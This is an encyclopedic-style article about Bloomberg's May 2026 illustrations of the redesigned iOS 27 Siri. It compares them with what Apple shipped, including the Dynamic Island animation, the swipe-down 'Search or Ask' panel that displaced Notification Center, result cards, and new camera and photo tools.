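# Bloomberg's May 2026 illustrations of the iOS 27 Siri interface

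## What Bloomberg published on May 28, 2026, and how the images were made

On May 28, 2026, the news agency Bloomberg published a set of illustrations of iOS 27, a then-unannounced version of the iPhone's operating system. They mainly showed a redesigned Siri, the iPhone's built-in assistant. Bloomberg drew the pictures itself; none came from Apple or from a phone running the software. They accompanied *Apple's iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026), an article by Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, which went online at 12:10 p.m. UTC. Apple presented iOS 27 on June 8 at WWDC, its yearly conference for developers, and released it to the public on September 14, so anyone can now compare the drawings with the finished product.

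### Siri before the redesign

Siri, which has been on the iPhone for almost fifteen years, answers spoken questions and carries out commands such as setting a timer or sending a message. The iPhone has also long had Spotlight, a search field for apps, files, messages and the web. Apple Intelligence, announced in 2024, is Apple's name for its AI features and the models behind them. The Dynamic Island, introduced in 2022, is the black pill-shaped area at the top of the screen on recent iPhones. It surrounds the camera and grows to show live information. In Bloomberg's account of iOS 27, a version of Siri running on Apple Intelligence moves into the Dynamic Island and takes over much of what Spotlight does.

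Apple had already demonstrated an improved Siri at WWDC in June 2024. *iOS 27's Siri App and 'Search or Ask' Feature*, from MacRumors, recalls that a user asked about their mother's flight and lunch reservation, and Siri found the answers in the Mail and Messages apps. The demonstration depended on what Apple calls personal context, the ability to use the owner's messages, emails, photos and calendar. Apple also promised onscreen awareness, the ability to answer questions about what was on the screen or act on it. The company advertised the new Siri when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, but had not shipped it by March 2025, when it acknowledged that the work would take longer.

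Apple was still dealing with the consequences in the month of Bloomberg's article. Buyers had brought a class action in the United States accusing Apple of false advertising and unfair competition, and on May 5, 2026, MacRumors reported that Apple would pay $250 million to settle it, with up to $95 for each eligible iPhone user. Engadget, in *Here's what Apple's Siri overhaul for iOS 27 could look like*, recalled a report by the technology news site The Information that the 2024 demonstration had been closer to an elaborate concept video. Apple's own demonstration had proved a poor guide to what iPhone owners would get, which is some reason not to dismiss Bloomberg's illustrations merely because Apple didn't make them.

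Gurman presented the redesign as Apple's attempt to recover from all this. He called it the biggest redesign in Siri's history and probably Tim Cook's last major product launch as chief executive before John Ternus, the head of hardware, took over.

### What the set contained and where it came from

9to5Mac's *iOS 27 leak reveals new Siri design, Camera app, more* described the pictures but didn't reprint most of them, out of respect for Bloomberg's paywall. It listed the new Siri interface, a separate Siri app, the Camera app, an AI grammar checker and new editing tools in Photos. Other outlets reproduced individual drawings, including the Siri app's page of past conversations and the panel that Bloomberg called "Search or Ask", where a user types or speaks a search, question or command. MacDailyNews' *Apple's iOS 27 previewed in new images* (2026) adds screenshots to the list of subjects,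 though Gurman doesn't mention them in his text. The drawings focus on the iPhone. BGR, in *This Is What Apple's Upgraded iOS 27 Siri Might Actually Look Like*, expected similar changes on the iPad and Mac, and noted that the overall look was still Liquid Glass, the translucent visual style Apple had introduced a year earlier with iOS 26.

Bloomberg attributed the drawings to "information viewed by Bloomberg and people with knowledge of the company's plans". Those people asked for anonymity because the software was not yet public. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment. Gurman warned that Apple often tests several designs of a feature internally, and that the version it introduced in June could differ. The Star in Malaysia also ran Bloomberg's full text, as *Apple's iOS 27 Siri overhaul and AI features previewed in new images*.

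iDrop News, in *Siri's New Island Home*, remarked that the word "information" was "doing a lot of work" in Gurman's sentence, because it was not clear whether he and his colleagues had seen real screenshots or had only received enough detail to envision them. An artist who copies a photograph of a screen reproduces Apple's choices, down to the wording of a button, while one who works from a spoken description has to invent the spacing, the icons and the sample text, and a reader can't tell which details were invented. A single picture can include both copied and invented details.

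A little evidence suggests that Bloomberg had real screens to work from. The word "viewed" suggests that Bloomberg saw a document, a photograph or a working phone, rather than only hearing about the interface. Two months earlier, Gurman had also quoted, word for word, a line of fine print from the Settings app of an internal, pre-release iOS 27, as MacRumors reported in *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature*. People rarely memorize fine print, so someone had probably copied it from a screen. That makes it more plausible that Bloomberg had real screens in May as well, but it doesn't establish it, least of all for every picture in the set.

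iDrop News pointed out that nobody could tell what stage the designs had reached when sources described them, or whether each was one of several that Apple was testing in parallel. A drawing that doesn't match the released software may therefore accurately show a design that Apple dropped. A matching text field at the bottom of a chat window proves very little, because most chatbot apps have one, but the exact wording of a label or the number of app icons in a panel is much harder to guess correctly.

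### "Leaked" images

Gurman announced the article on social media as "a first look with renders", and Bloomberg calls the pictures illustrations from the article's second paragraph on. Several outlets still used "leak" or "leaked" in their headlines. MacRumors ended its headline with "Shown in Leaked Images", but its article called the pictures "re-created screenshots" and then "renders". 9to5Mac put "leak" in its headline and explained in its first paragraph that Bloomberg had created the illustrations. iDrop News had "Massive iOS 27 Leak" in its headline, though it told readers that these were not leaked images "per se". Cult of Mac was more careful and called them mockups in *Detailed iOS 27 renders show Siri's big makeover*.

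The headlines had some basis, because information about Apple's plans had leaked. But the images were renders made by Bloomberg, not leaked screenshots, and some readers judged them as if they were Apple's own work. One commenter under the MacRumors article complained, "This doesn't look like anything Apple would make," and hoped that the real design would be better.

Redrawing a screen instead of publishing the original can protect the source, but it doesn't necessarily protect the publisher, as the case of Jon Prosser shows. Prosser, a YouTuber, published re-created images of iOS 26 in the spring of 2025, before Apple had announced it. According to AppleInsider, he re-created them to shield his source. On July 17, 2025, Apple sued him and an acquaintance, Michael Ramacciotti, for misappropriating trade secrets and violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.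 Apple alleges that the two coordinated to break into a development iPhone belonging to one of its engineers, Ethan Lipnik, and that Ramacciotti showed Prosser the unreleased software over FaceTime. According to AppleInsider's summary, Apple argues that this went beyond passive leaking, so the dispute is much more about how the men got the information than about the pictures they made from it. The court entered a default against Prosser in October 2025 because he had not answered the complaint, and a judge set it aside in June 2026, as Mendes (2026) reported in *Judge agrees to set aside default entered against Jon Prosser*. In his formal answer, which MacRumors covered in *YouTuber Jon Prosser Responds to Apple's Lawsuit Over iOS 26 Leaks* (2026), Prosser admitted the call but denied any conspiracy and denied that what he saw contained trade secrets. In December 2026 the case was still in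 discovery, the evidence-gathering phase. Apple wanted a trial on June 15, 2027, and Prosser wanted discovery to run until January 2028; the court had approved neither schedule, according to Vegvari (2026) in *Leaker Jon Prosser Seeks Year-Long Delay in Apple's iOS 26 Leaks Lawsuit*.

### What Bloomberg had already reported in words

For a regular reader of Gurman's, the May 28 article contained little news apart from the pictures. 9to5Mac wrote that it largely repeated his earlier reports, and iDrop News called it a game of show-and-tell. The main pieces had come out over the preceding two months:

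- **March 24:** Apple was testing a standalone Siri app. Gurman had previously said that Apple would not build one, as MacRumors noted in *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* (2026).
- **Late March:** the app would come with "Extensions", a way to connect chatbots from other companies to Siri, and the App Store would have a section for them.
- **April 19:** Apple's own promotional graphic for WWDC, Gurman wrote, offered a glimpse of the new Siri. He described a "Search or Ask" prompt in the Dynamic Island, apparently with a glowing cursor.
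- **April 29:** the Camera app would gain a Siri mode, with the ability to scan nutrition labels.
- **May 12:** Gurman described the interface as a whole, in enough detail that an illustrator could have started from the text.

According to MacRumors' article *iOS 27 Getting Major Siri Redesign With Chat Interface and Dedicated App*, the May 12 report already described Siri's animation in the Dynamic Island, a transparent card for results, the swipe from the top centre of the screen that opens Search or Ask, a Siri app with past chats in a grid of rectangles, and the "+" button for starting a new conversation.

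When a May 28 illustration agrees with a May 12 report, it doesn't independently confirm that report, because the reporter is the same and the sources may be too. But a written report can leave open how large a card is, how much of the screen it covers and what sits next to what, while an illustration has to show all of this. That gives readers many more chances to find errors in the reporting.

### The Camera and Photos pictures

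One drawing showed the Camera app with a Siri mode next to Photo and Video. Gurman wrote that this mode would replace Visual Intelligence, Apple's feature for asking about things in the camera's view, and would let users send a photo to another company's AI agent or run a Google reverse image search. He thought the more prominent place might also get people used to visual AI before Apple released smart glasses or AirPods with cameras. Apple did announce a Siri mode in the Camera app on June 8 (Apple, 2026). Tapping the shutter button shares the camera's view with Siri, and Apple's examples included splitting a restaurant bill and estimating the nutritional content of a plate of food.

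A second Camera drawing showed a panel called Add Widgets, where users could choose the controls along the top of the screen. PhoneArena, in *I was excited for the biggest iPhone Camera app upgrade in years*, described its three groups: Basic, Manual and Settings. Apple did not mention the panel at WWDC, and the first beta of iOS 27 did not include it, so in June the drawing looked wrong. Gurman said he believed Apple was holding the feature back for the iPhone 18 Pro. On September 9, just after Apple unveiled that phone, the panel appeared in the release candidate, the near-final version that developers receive. MacRumors, in *iOS 27 RC Adds Long-Rumored Camera App Controls Customization* (2026), found that Apple had named it "Add Photo Controls" and had apparently made it available on every iPhone able to run iOS 27. Users can choose from up to twelve controls, depending on the model, including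 depth, the timer and Night mode, the three that Gurman had mentioned in May. The drawing had shown the function correctly, though under a different name.

The Photos drawings showed new AI editing tools. Extend generates scenery beyond the edge of a picture, such as, in Gurman's example, the lower half of a building that the photographer had cut off. Reframe changes the perspective of a photo after it is taken. According to PhoneArena, Gurman had reported earlier that both were performing unreliably in Apple's internal tests and that the company might delay them or scale them back. Apple announced both on June 8. Extend kept its name, and Reframe became Spatial Reframing. The user drags the photo to shift the viewpoint, and the software generates new image content only where the shift exposes a gap, according to Apple (2026). Gurman's earlier report had tied Reframe to spatial photos, which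 carry depth information, but the announced tool works on all photos, as Engadget noted in *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools*. MacDailyNews also listed a tool called Enhance, for automatic improvements to light and colour, but Apple's June 8 announcement of its new photo tools doesn't include one by that name.

Apple also confirmed the grammar checker that 9to5Mac had seen in the illustrations, which proofreads automatically as the user types. The same announcement included several features that Gurman had described in the text, such as shortcuts that users create by describing them and AI-generated wallpapers for the Lock Screen. He had said that another feature, editing photos by typed or spoken request, might not be ready for the first version of iOS 27.

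## Siri in the Dynamic Island

Gurman described two ways of starting the new Siri. The first, already familiar to iPhone owners, is to say "Siri" or hold down the power (side) button. In iOS 27, he wrote in the article that The Star also ran, either action would trigger "a redesigned Siri animation in the Dynamic Island". He considered this the best method for spoken questions and searches. The second is to swipe down from the top centre of the screen, which opens the Search or Ask panel.

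### Siri's earlier looks and the planned one

Siri used to appear as an orb at the bottom of the iPhone's screen. In 2024, Apple replaced the orb with a band of light around the edge of the display on phones that could run Apple Intelligence. The light ran through blue, purple, pink and orange, the colours Apple used for Apple Intelligence as a whole (Macworld, *Massive iOS 27 leak shows off Apple's new Siri app*, 2026). The glow had been on iPhones for only about 18 months when Bloomberg published illustrations of its replacement.

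Bloomberg's illustrations show Siri at the top of the screen with a much darker look. Macworld still noticed a slight rainbow reflection around the search bar, but called the new look "much more restrained".

Bonifield (2026), in *These new iOS 27 renders hint at Siri's big redesign*, described a pill-shaped chat bubble popping out of the Dynamic Island, with a drop-down menu offering Ask, Siri and ChatGPT. That bubble is the Search or Ask panel, which opens after a swipe. It is easy to confuse with the separate animation that appears when a user says "Siri", which Gurman had already described in writing on May 12. According to iClarified's summary of his report, *iOS 27 to Bring Massive Siri Redesign, Dynamic Island Integration* (2026), a "large pill-shaped animation" appears at the top of the display. Bloomberg's account of the voice animation therefore rests mostly on Gurman's text rather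 than on the drawings.

In his April report on Apple's WWDC graphic, Gurman said the glowing cursor would resemble the highlighting of the number 26 in that graphic, according to MacRumors' *Apple Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026). He also expected a "thin glow" around the edges of the Dynamic Island whenever someone called up Siri, and another in the search bar of the Siri app. The highlighting could easily have meant nothing, so the reliability of these claims depended on what else Gurman knew.

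### What Apple showed, and what testers saw

On June 8 Apple introduced the rebuilt assistant under the name Siri AI. Apple says iPhone users can start it by saying "Hey Siri", using the side button, or swiping down from the Dynamic Island. Gurman had called the new Siri an "always-on agent". He probably meant that it would be available everywhere in the system, not that it would sit in the island permanently, since all three methods require the user to do something.

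Developers got a beta the same day, and its Siri animation was indeed pill-shaped. MacRumors' *Siri Uses Pill Shape to Hide the Dynamic Island in iOS 27* (2026) described a glowing, swirling orb that expands out of the Dynamic Island and takes on its elongated shape. Like Apple's other animations for the island, it hides the holes in the display. The light around the edge of the screen was gone. All Things How added that requests appear in a compact interface around the island.

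The finished software kept the familiar ways of starting Siri. *iOS 27 Review* (Moren, 2026), published on the site Six Colors on the day of the release, listed a long press on the side button and the wake word, the spoken name that makes the phone start listening. Moren described the new search interface as "a black liquid glass bubble with silver overtones". He was describing the panel for searching and typing, not the voice animation, but his description is a useful check on the colours in Bloomberg's drawings. The black matches, but Moren saw silver where Macworld had seen a hint of rainbow. I wouldn't count that as much of an error, because a translucent material looks different depending on what is behind it.

 

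The details Gurman reported in April matched the beta less closely. The beta's animation does glow, but it is a swirling orb that covers the whole island rather than a thin line of light around it. Gurman may have been describing an earlier design or only one stage of the animation.

He deserves the most credit for getting the location right. Apple had introduced the edge glow less than two years earlier, and few people would have expected the company to drop it so soon. The pill shape was much easier to predict, since almost anything that expands from a pill-shaped cutout will have a similar shape.

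Two commenters under the MacRumors article preferred the old rainbow glow to the floating bubble. One of them, whose comment was the most popular with 15 votes, found the bubble "less... friendly(?)".

### Devices with and without an island

Bloomberg drew Siri on an iPhone with a Dynamic Island, but many devices that run Siri AI don't have one. The table combines Apple's June list of supported models with what Apple and early testers said about how Siri looks on each.

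| Device | Supported models | How Siri appears |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and all iPhone 16 models or later | A pill in the Dynamic Island, on models that have one |
| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro), and models with an M1 chip or later | A round orb; Siri is also part of Spotlight |
| Mac | M1 or later | A round orb; Siri is also part of Spotlight |
| Apple Vision Pro | All | A 3D object that users can place anywhere around them |
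| Apple Watch | Series 10 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, with a supported iPhone nearby | Conversations on the wrist |

The iPhones on the list are the iPhone 15 Pro and newer. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features Revealed in Biggest Leak Yet* (2026) had predicted this on May 28 because only those iPhones can run Apple Intelligence. The cutoff excludes some phones that have the Dynamic Island, starting with the iPhone 14 Pro.

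The iPhone 16e can run Siri AI, but it has a notch instead of a Dynamic Island. "Where will Siri live?!" a commenter asked under MacRumors' May 12 article. Apple didn't answer that in its June announcement, which describes only the Dynamic Island version for iPhones. Owners of a 16e can still call up Siri by voice or with the side button, since neither depends on the island.

Some devices that support Siri AI don't get its more expressive voices, which have adjustable pace, or its more accurate dictation. Both features need Apple's most advanced on-device model. Among the iPhones on sale in June, only the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max could run that model. iPads with an M4 chip or later and Macs with an M3 or later can also run it if they have at least 12GB of memory. The Vision Pro with an M5 chip also gets the voices.

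In October, Apple also brought Siri AI to a new Apple TV 4K and a new HomePod mini speaker. A Dynamic Island would make no sense on either product. In its news listing, Apple described the Apple TV 4K as "supercharged by Siri AI" (Apple, 2026).

### Languages

Siri AI launched as an English-only beta. At its September iPhone event, Apple promised five more languages for the following month, as Engadget reported in *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. They arrived on October 26 with iOS 27.2. In a notice quoted in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026), Apple also promised Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year.

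That would make ten languages, compared with the sixteen Apple listed for Apple Intelligence in June, counting Traditional and Simplified Chinese separately. The other six are Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Swedish and Simplified Chinese. Apple hasn't linked the order to regulation, but the pattern suggests a connection. The first five are spoken mainly in the European Union, where Siri AI isn't available on iPhones. Simplified Chinese is the written standard in mainland China, where Apple was still working through regulatory requirements when it announced the feature.

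### Did the pill give away the iPhone 18 Pro?

While iOS 27 was in beta, some writers tried to use Siri's shape to predict Apple's next phone. Siri is a circle in its app icon, in Apple's promotional artwork, and on the iPad and Mac. It is stretched only on the iPhone. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI hints at new iPhone 18 Pro design change* argued that this difference "strongly hints" at a narrower Dynamic Island on the iPhone 18 Pro that a round Siri could cover.

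A leaker known as Ice Universe had already claimed that the Dynamic Island would shrink from about 20.7 mm to about 13.5 mm in width, or by roughly 35%, according to MacRumors. Apple would do this by moving parts of Face ID, its face-recognition system, under the display. A circle has to be at least as wide as the cutout it hides, so the smaller island would allow a much smaller circle.

A 9to5Mac reader replied that "none of these things confirm each other", and had the better argument. Apple's other devices gave it good reason to choose an orb, and it needed a pill for the iPhones people already owned, so Siri would have looked the same in the beta whether or not a new island was on the way. Notebookcheck also noted that the standard iPhone 18 was expected to keep the wider island, in which case Apple would need the pill for years.

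These articles all predate Apple's unveiling of the iPhone 18 Pro in September, so they don't show how wide its island is or whether Siri forms a circle there. Even a narrower island would support Ice Universe's measurements more than it would support the inference from Siri's shape.

### Sharing the space

The Dynamic Island already shows Live Activities, running updates such as a timer, a sports score or the progress of a delivery. The old Siri glow appeared at the edge of the screen and left the island clear, whereas the new orb expands over it. One can object that Siri now obstructs the information the island was built to display, but people already look there to see what their phone is doing, and a spoken request usually takes only a few seconds.

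The tester in Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* found the swipe area for Siri "a bit cramped" but hoped to get used to it. It sat at the top of the screen between two existing areas, where swiping down opened notifications on the left and Control Center, the panel of quick settings, on the right. People who start Siri by voice or with the side button avoid this problem.

Users may not be looking at the screen when they talk to Siri. Moren was driving when he used CarPlay, Apple's in-car system, to ask Siri for an episode of a history podcast about the American Revolution. He didn't subscribe to the podcast or know the episode's exact title. Siri found it after a pause, and he told it to press play. On a walk, he asked through his AirPods how far away a skyscraper was, without taking out his phone. Siri gave him an answer, but he realized that it had plotted directions to the building.

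## The swipe-down "Search or Ask" panel

Gurman called the swipe that opens Search or Ask "entirely new". It would work on the Home Screen and inside any app. iPhone owners had used the same swipe since 2011 to see their notifications. In the text that The Star carried, Gurman wrote in one parenthetical sentence that Notification Center, the list of recent alerts, could now be opened from the top left. Most later complaints about the panel have been about Notification Center's move.

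### What was in the panel

The main element is the text field. According to iClarified, Gurman's May 12 report had placed it inside the Dynamic Island, with a microphone button for people who would rather speak. The panel also had a button for sending a question to another company's assistant. Gurman saw the panel mainly as a place for typing and getting things done.

The rest of the panel holds suggestions. Gurman listed eight frequently used apps, recent web searches, actions such as recording a voice memo, and a weather panel that appears in the morning or evening. He wrote that this was "the same interface" that iOS 26 used for Siri Suggestions, the apps and actions an iPhone suggests before the user types anything, but MacRumors described it as a revamped version. If Gurman was right, Bloomberg's illustrator could have copied this part from any current iPhone and needed inside information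 only for the field in the island and the swipe that opens it.

It is less clear which of the suggestions reached users in September. Apple's help page *Use Spotlight Search on your iPhone, iPad or iPod touch*, which covers iOS 27 and older versions, lists switches for suggested apps and recent searches, so those two probably survived. The page doesn't give a number of apps or mention a weather panel.

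### What Spotlight could already do

Gurman also said people could use the panel to open apps, start text messages, ask about the weather, add calendar appointments, search their notes, trigger shortcuts within apps, and search the web with Apple's new AI-powered search. Answers would appear on a card below the island.

Much of this would have been familiar to anyone who used Spotlight in iOS 26. Since iOS 17, Spotlight had offered some actions in its search results. Users could search for the Notes app and create a note from the results, or search for Airplane Mode and switch it on. They could also search for a contact and then call, message or FaceTime that person. Spotlight could also find photos of a particular person at a particular place.

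To message someone in the old Spotlight, people searched for the contact and then chose the message button. With Siri AI they can type the whole request, such as "Add a 3pm Tuesday meeting with the neighbor to my calendar", an example MacRumors gave in August. A beta user wrote in Digital Trends' *3 Siri AI features that have genuinely improved my day to day* that web questions used to send him to a page of links in Safari, while the new search usually gave a short answer on the spot. He most liked using it to find emails, because he considered Apple Mail's own search really bad.

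Users could also already type to Siri from inside an app. Digital Trends' *How to type to Siri on your iPhone* explained in January 2025 that double-tapping the bottom edge of the screen opened a text field for Siri in any app. Users first had to turn on Type to Siri in Settings, so many may never have come across it.

Spotlight had been tied to the Home Screen. Jain complained in *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island* that iPhone owners couldn't open it from within an app, whereas Mac users can press Command and the space bar anywhere. "Entirely new" is therefore a fair description of the combination, a single field for system search and typed requests that people can open over any app without setup, but it is too strong for the gesture or for typing to Siri.

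### Who gets the top edge

Apple introduced Notification Center in iOS 5, and for years a swipe down from the top of the screen opened it. A swipe up from the bottom opened Control Center. Smith (2026) recounts in *If Your iPhone's Notification Swipe Stopped Working, Here's Why* that Apple moved Control Center to the top right in 2017 because the iPhone X had no Home button and needed the bottom edge for unlocking the phone and switching apps. Notification Center still opened from the top left and centre. In iOS 27, it no longer opens from the centre.

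| Where the downward swipe starts | iOS 26, or iOS 27 without Siri AI | iOS 27 with Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | Notification Center | Notification Center |
| Top centre | Notification Center | Search or Ask |
| Top right | Control Center | Control Center |
| Middle of the Home Screen | Spotlight | Search or Ask, which includes Spotlight's results |

Swiping down from the top left works as before, and Smith expected that people who already swiped there wouldn't mind the change much. But Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad*, as it stood in May 2026, told people to swipe down from the top centre of the screen. The Lock Screen is separate, because people open Notification Center there by swiping up.

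On June 5, three days before WWDC, Gurman added that notifications would slide in from the left instead of dropping from the top, "aligning with the new gesture system", in a passage that the gadget site Stuff quoted. Users can tell from the direction of the animation where to find an alert later. Beta users soon saw the new animation, which Cult of Mac described in *iOS 27 just broke your oldest iPhone habit*.

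MacRumors' *iOS 27 Notifications Will Slide in From Left Side* (2026) added its own guess that the new gesture might be limited to the iPhone 15 Pro and newer if the panel needed Apple Intelligence. The guess was correct, but another condition applied that Gurman hadn't mentioned in May.

### What Apple shipped

Apple confirmed the swipe in its June 8 press release but didn't mention Notification Center. Two days later, after trying the first beta for 9to5Mac, Hall (2026) reported in *iOS 27 just broke 15 years of muscle memory* that the old swipe still works by default and changes only once the owner turns on Siri AI. Hall found that Siri then took up most of the top edge on both the iPhone and the iPad.

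Cult of Mac reported that that first beta left barely any room for Notification Center, and even less for people who had hidden the date or the AM/PM label. In the second beta, Apple gave Notification Center and Control Center roughly equal zones on either side of Siri. PhoneArena's *Siri just hijacked my favorite iPhone gesture* described each zone as about two columns of apps wide. That figure must describe the iPad, which appears in the accompanying picture, because an iPhone's Home Screen has only four columns and two on each side would leave no room for Siri.

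In October, after the release, Hall (2026) wrote in *iOS 27 breaks 15 years of muscle memory on iPhone and iPad* that the new swipe had shipped, though its behaviour had changed slightly between the first two betas. His subheading said that Siri had "a lot of" the top edge, rather than "most of" it as in June. On December 5, Smith described the same arrangement, with notifications on the left, Siri in the centre and Control Center on the right.

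The change is less optional in practice than "by default" suggests. iOS 27 asks people to enable Siri AI after they update, according to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, and anyone who agrees also gets the new gesture. During the beta, some testers then spent between a few minutes and a few days on a waiting list. Their notification swipe presumably worked until they got access, so they may not have connected its loss with their decision to enable Siri AI.

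Bloomberg had the field's wording right, except that Apple writes "Search or ask" with a lower-case "a" in its support instructions. Users can also open the field by touching and holding text, an image or a document and then tapping Ask Siri, which Gurman's May 28 article didn't mention.

### The merger with Spotlight

Swiping down in the middle of the Home Screen now also opens the Search or Ask panel. Moren described it as Siri's "new home", combined with Spotlight, and found that swiping down from the top centre opened the same interface in every app. MacRumors went further, writing that Search or Ask replaces the old Spotlight on the iPhone. MacRumors' *iPadOS 27* gives the same description for the iPad.

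Apple still uses the name Spotlight. In its Spotlight instructions, it writes that owners of supported devices "can also access Siri AI when you swipe down", which makes Siri sound like an addition to search. The distinction hardly matters to someone typing into the field, but the two products share settings. Hiding an app or its content from search also prevents Siri AI from finding personal context in that app, so someone who did this years ago to tidy up their search results may now wonder why Siri can't find a message.

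The merger doesn't apply to iPhone and iPad owners in the European Union, who can't get Siri AI, or to owners of iPhones that can't run Apple Intelligence. Both groups keep Spotlight and the old notification swipe.

It is less clear whether the gesture works on phones with a notch. Jain tried the swipe from the top on an iPhone 16e and a 17e in the first beta, and it didn't work on either, though he thought Apple might extend it later. The lack of a Dynamic Island can't be the whole explanation, since iPads don't have one either but do have the gesture. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still lists the swipe under the instruction to use the Dynamic Island, which suggests that Apple hasn't extended it. But according to Apple's Spotlight page, Siri AI is available through the search swipe on any device that supports it, so 16e owners should at least get the merged search on the Home Screen.

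### Fifteen years of habit

The most common complaint is that people are used to the old gesture. Cult of Mac predicted that users would swipe in the wrong place for the first few weeks. Hall took longer to adapt. He had written about the change in June and was "still adjusting" in October.

A second round of complaints came from Japan after the October 26 update brought Siri AI to Japanese speakers. Two days later, Funaki (2026) wrote in *iOS27.2で上からスワイプするとSiri AIが出る、通知センターを開く方法*, a Japanese guide to accessing notifications, that more and more users were having trouble opening Notification Center or were starting Siri by accident. The timing fits Hall's finding that the gesture depends on Siri AI rather than iOS 27 itself.

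Cult of Mac and PhoneArena both cited the iPhone X as a precedent for users changing their habits. People got used to Control Center's new location, though PhoneArena recalled that it took a few months. The comparison is a little generous to Apple. In 2017 the company had removed a button and needed room for the gestures that replaced it, whereas in 2026 people could already start Siri by voice or with the side button.

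*用户15年的操作习惯被苹果强行改变* ("Users' 15-year habit forcibly changed by Apple"), a 2026 post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, raises an objection that practice won't fix. The top left corner is the hardest part of the screen to reach for someone holding the phone in the right hand. On a large model such as a Pro Max, they may have to shift their grip just to read an alert. The post also cites an unnamed technology outlet whose writer still disliked the gesture after months and would turn it off without hesitation. This is weak evidence of what users in general think, but anyone with a large phone can check the point about reach.

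Some readers had dismissed the new Siri before Apple announced anything. The most popular comment under MacRumors' May 28 article, with 16 votes, called it "Made to be switched off." Another commenter expected a new "Copilot button", a reference to Microsoft's AI assistant. In a later PhoneArena poll on the swipe, eight of the thirteen voters wanted their notifications back and four were willing to get used to the change, but the sample is too small to mean much.

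### The case for the change

Jain makes the best case for the gesture. He had switched from iPhone to Android, and after a week with the beta on an iPhone Air, he counted the swipe among his most-used features. He could look for another app while watching YouTube, or do a sum while checking his bank balance, without switching to the calculator.

Siri's onscreen awareness also helped him. With his Gmail inbox open, he asked for the emails from his employer, and Siri picked them out. While a song was playing, he asked when it had come out, without naming it, and during a Spider-Man trailer he asked who the actors were. These questions depend on the app staying on screen, so a search field available only on the Home Screen would be of little use for them.

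None of this shows that the panel had to take over the notification swipe. Apple could have opened it with the double tap at the bottom of the screen, which was already the gesture for typing to Siri. (Apple now lists the double tap only for the older Siri.) PhoneArena pointed out that a downward swipe on Android phones still opens notifications, while Google's assistant, Gemini, has its own trigger. Jain had long been asking about what was on the screen of his Android phone.

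Apple has not explained its choice, according to Smith. He suspected that Apple wanted its new assistant in the most prominent place because the company was behind its competitors, and the Chinese post similarly assumed that Apple hoped to make people use Siri more often. If they are right, the double tap would have been a poor substitute, because few people discover a gesture that they have to turn on first. Millions of people already swipe down every day, and they will see the new Siri whether or not they were looking for it. That is good for Apple and for people who search a lot, but many people check their notifications far more often than they search.

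### Getting the old swipe back

A separate switch for the swipe would have avoided most of the argument, and PhoneArena hoped in June that Apple would add one. Apple lets people stop the side button from starting Siri, under Settings > Siri > Requests, but lists no such option for the swipe. Funaki looked for one on an iPhone 17 running iOS 27.2 and found that the top-edge gestures couldn't be customized. There was still no switch on November 25, according to 凤凰网.

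The only way to restore the old gesture is to give up Siri AI. The user opens Settings, taps Siri, turns Siri off and on again, and chooses Siri Classic, Apple's name for the previous version. Swiping down from the centre of the top edge then opens Notification Center as before, but the user loses onscreen awareness and requests that involve several apps.

Funaki suggested two workarounds for people who want to keep Siri AI, both in the iPhone's accessibility settings. Back Tap can open Notification Center with a double tap on the back of the phone. AssistiveTouch puts a round button on the screen that can do the same with a single tap. Funaki recommended Back Tap to anyone who doesn't want the extra button.

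## Result cards for answers and actions

After someone asks Siri a question or gives it a task, the reply appears on a result card that drops from the Dynamic Island. Gurman called it a "transparent results card" in his May 12 report, according to MacRumors. In the May 28 text that The Star ran, he called it a "rich text card that pops out of the Dynamic Island" and didn't mention transparency.

The card can be both transparent and rich-text, because a transparent panel can hold formatted text. The May 12 report had already mentioned bullet points and large images, and MacRumors (2026) still described the card as transparent on June 2, after the drawings had appeared.

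9to5Mac's list of the drawings includes the new Siri interface but has no separate entry for a result card. Gurman's text is therefore a better guide than the drawings to what Bloomberg expected of the cards.

### Kinds of card

The May 28 article lists cards for people, places, news headlines, weather forecasts and sports scores. Other cards show the user's notes, text messages, emails, contacts, calendar appointments and reminders. Some of these cards would also appear in longer conversations. The May 12 report had mentioned small cards in conversations for the weather, notes and upcoming appointments.

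Gurman's list covers information, but Siri also uses cards to report completed actions. A screenshot of the beta from JC Mobile App Studio shows Siri confirming in the Dynamic Island that it has created a note called "Beta Test", with the text the user had dictated. While Siri searches the calendar, mail or reminders, it displays "Looking over results".

Apps can also supply their own cards. In July, Federico Viticci, who reviews Apple's software for the site MacStories, asked Siri to create a note in Drafts, a note-taking app from another company. Siri showed Drafts' own card and created the note in seconds, he wrote in the site's *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*. Gurman's May 28 article didn't mention cards designed by other companies.

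### From a card to a conversation

A commenter under MacRumors' May 12 article complained that the old Siri's answers disappeared before there was time to finish reading them. In the new design, swiping on the card continues the conversation.

Gurman's two reports differ on where that swipe leads. On May 28 he wrote that swiping down further would open a chatbot-style conversation inside the Siri app. According to MacRumors' accounts of his earlier reporting, the swipe opens a conversation that looks like an iMessage chat, and the user can then choose to move to the full app.

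The software Apple released to testers seems closer to the earlier version. MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026) found that swiping on a response brought up more information and allowed follow-up questions. Viticci photographed a ship in the port of Gaeta, and Siri identified it as the Palinuro, an Italian Navy training vessel. He asked his first follow-up questions in a floating panel and only later continued in the Siri app, which had saved the conversation. He had started from the camera rather than a search, so his experience doesn't show what every card does.

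Apple says users can extend "almost any response" in this way. TechYes (2026) described one such exchange, in which the tester asked about wilting flowers, then asked for a garden centre "near home" and had Siri make a reminder list for the garden repairs.

### How a request becomes an action

On June 8, Apple outlined the system behind the cards, in which a component called the system orchestrator coordinates the work. According to *WWDC 2026* (2026), a report on the conference by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, the orchestrator can draw on the user's personal context, knowledge from the web and actions in apps.

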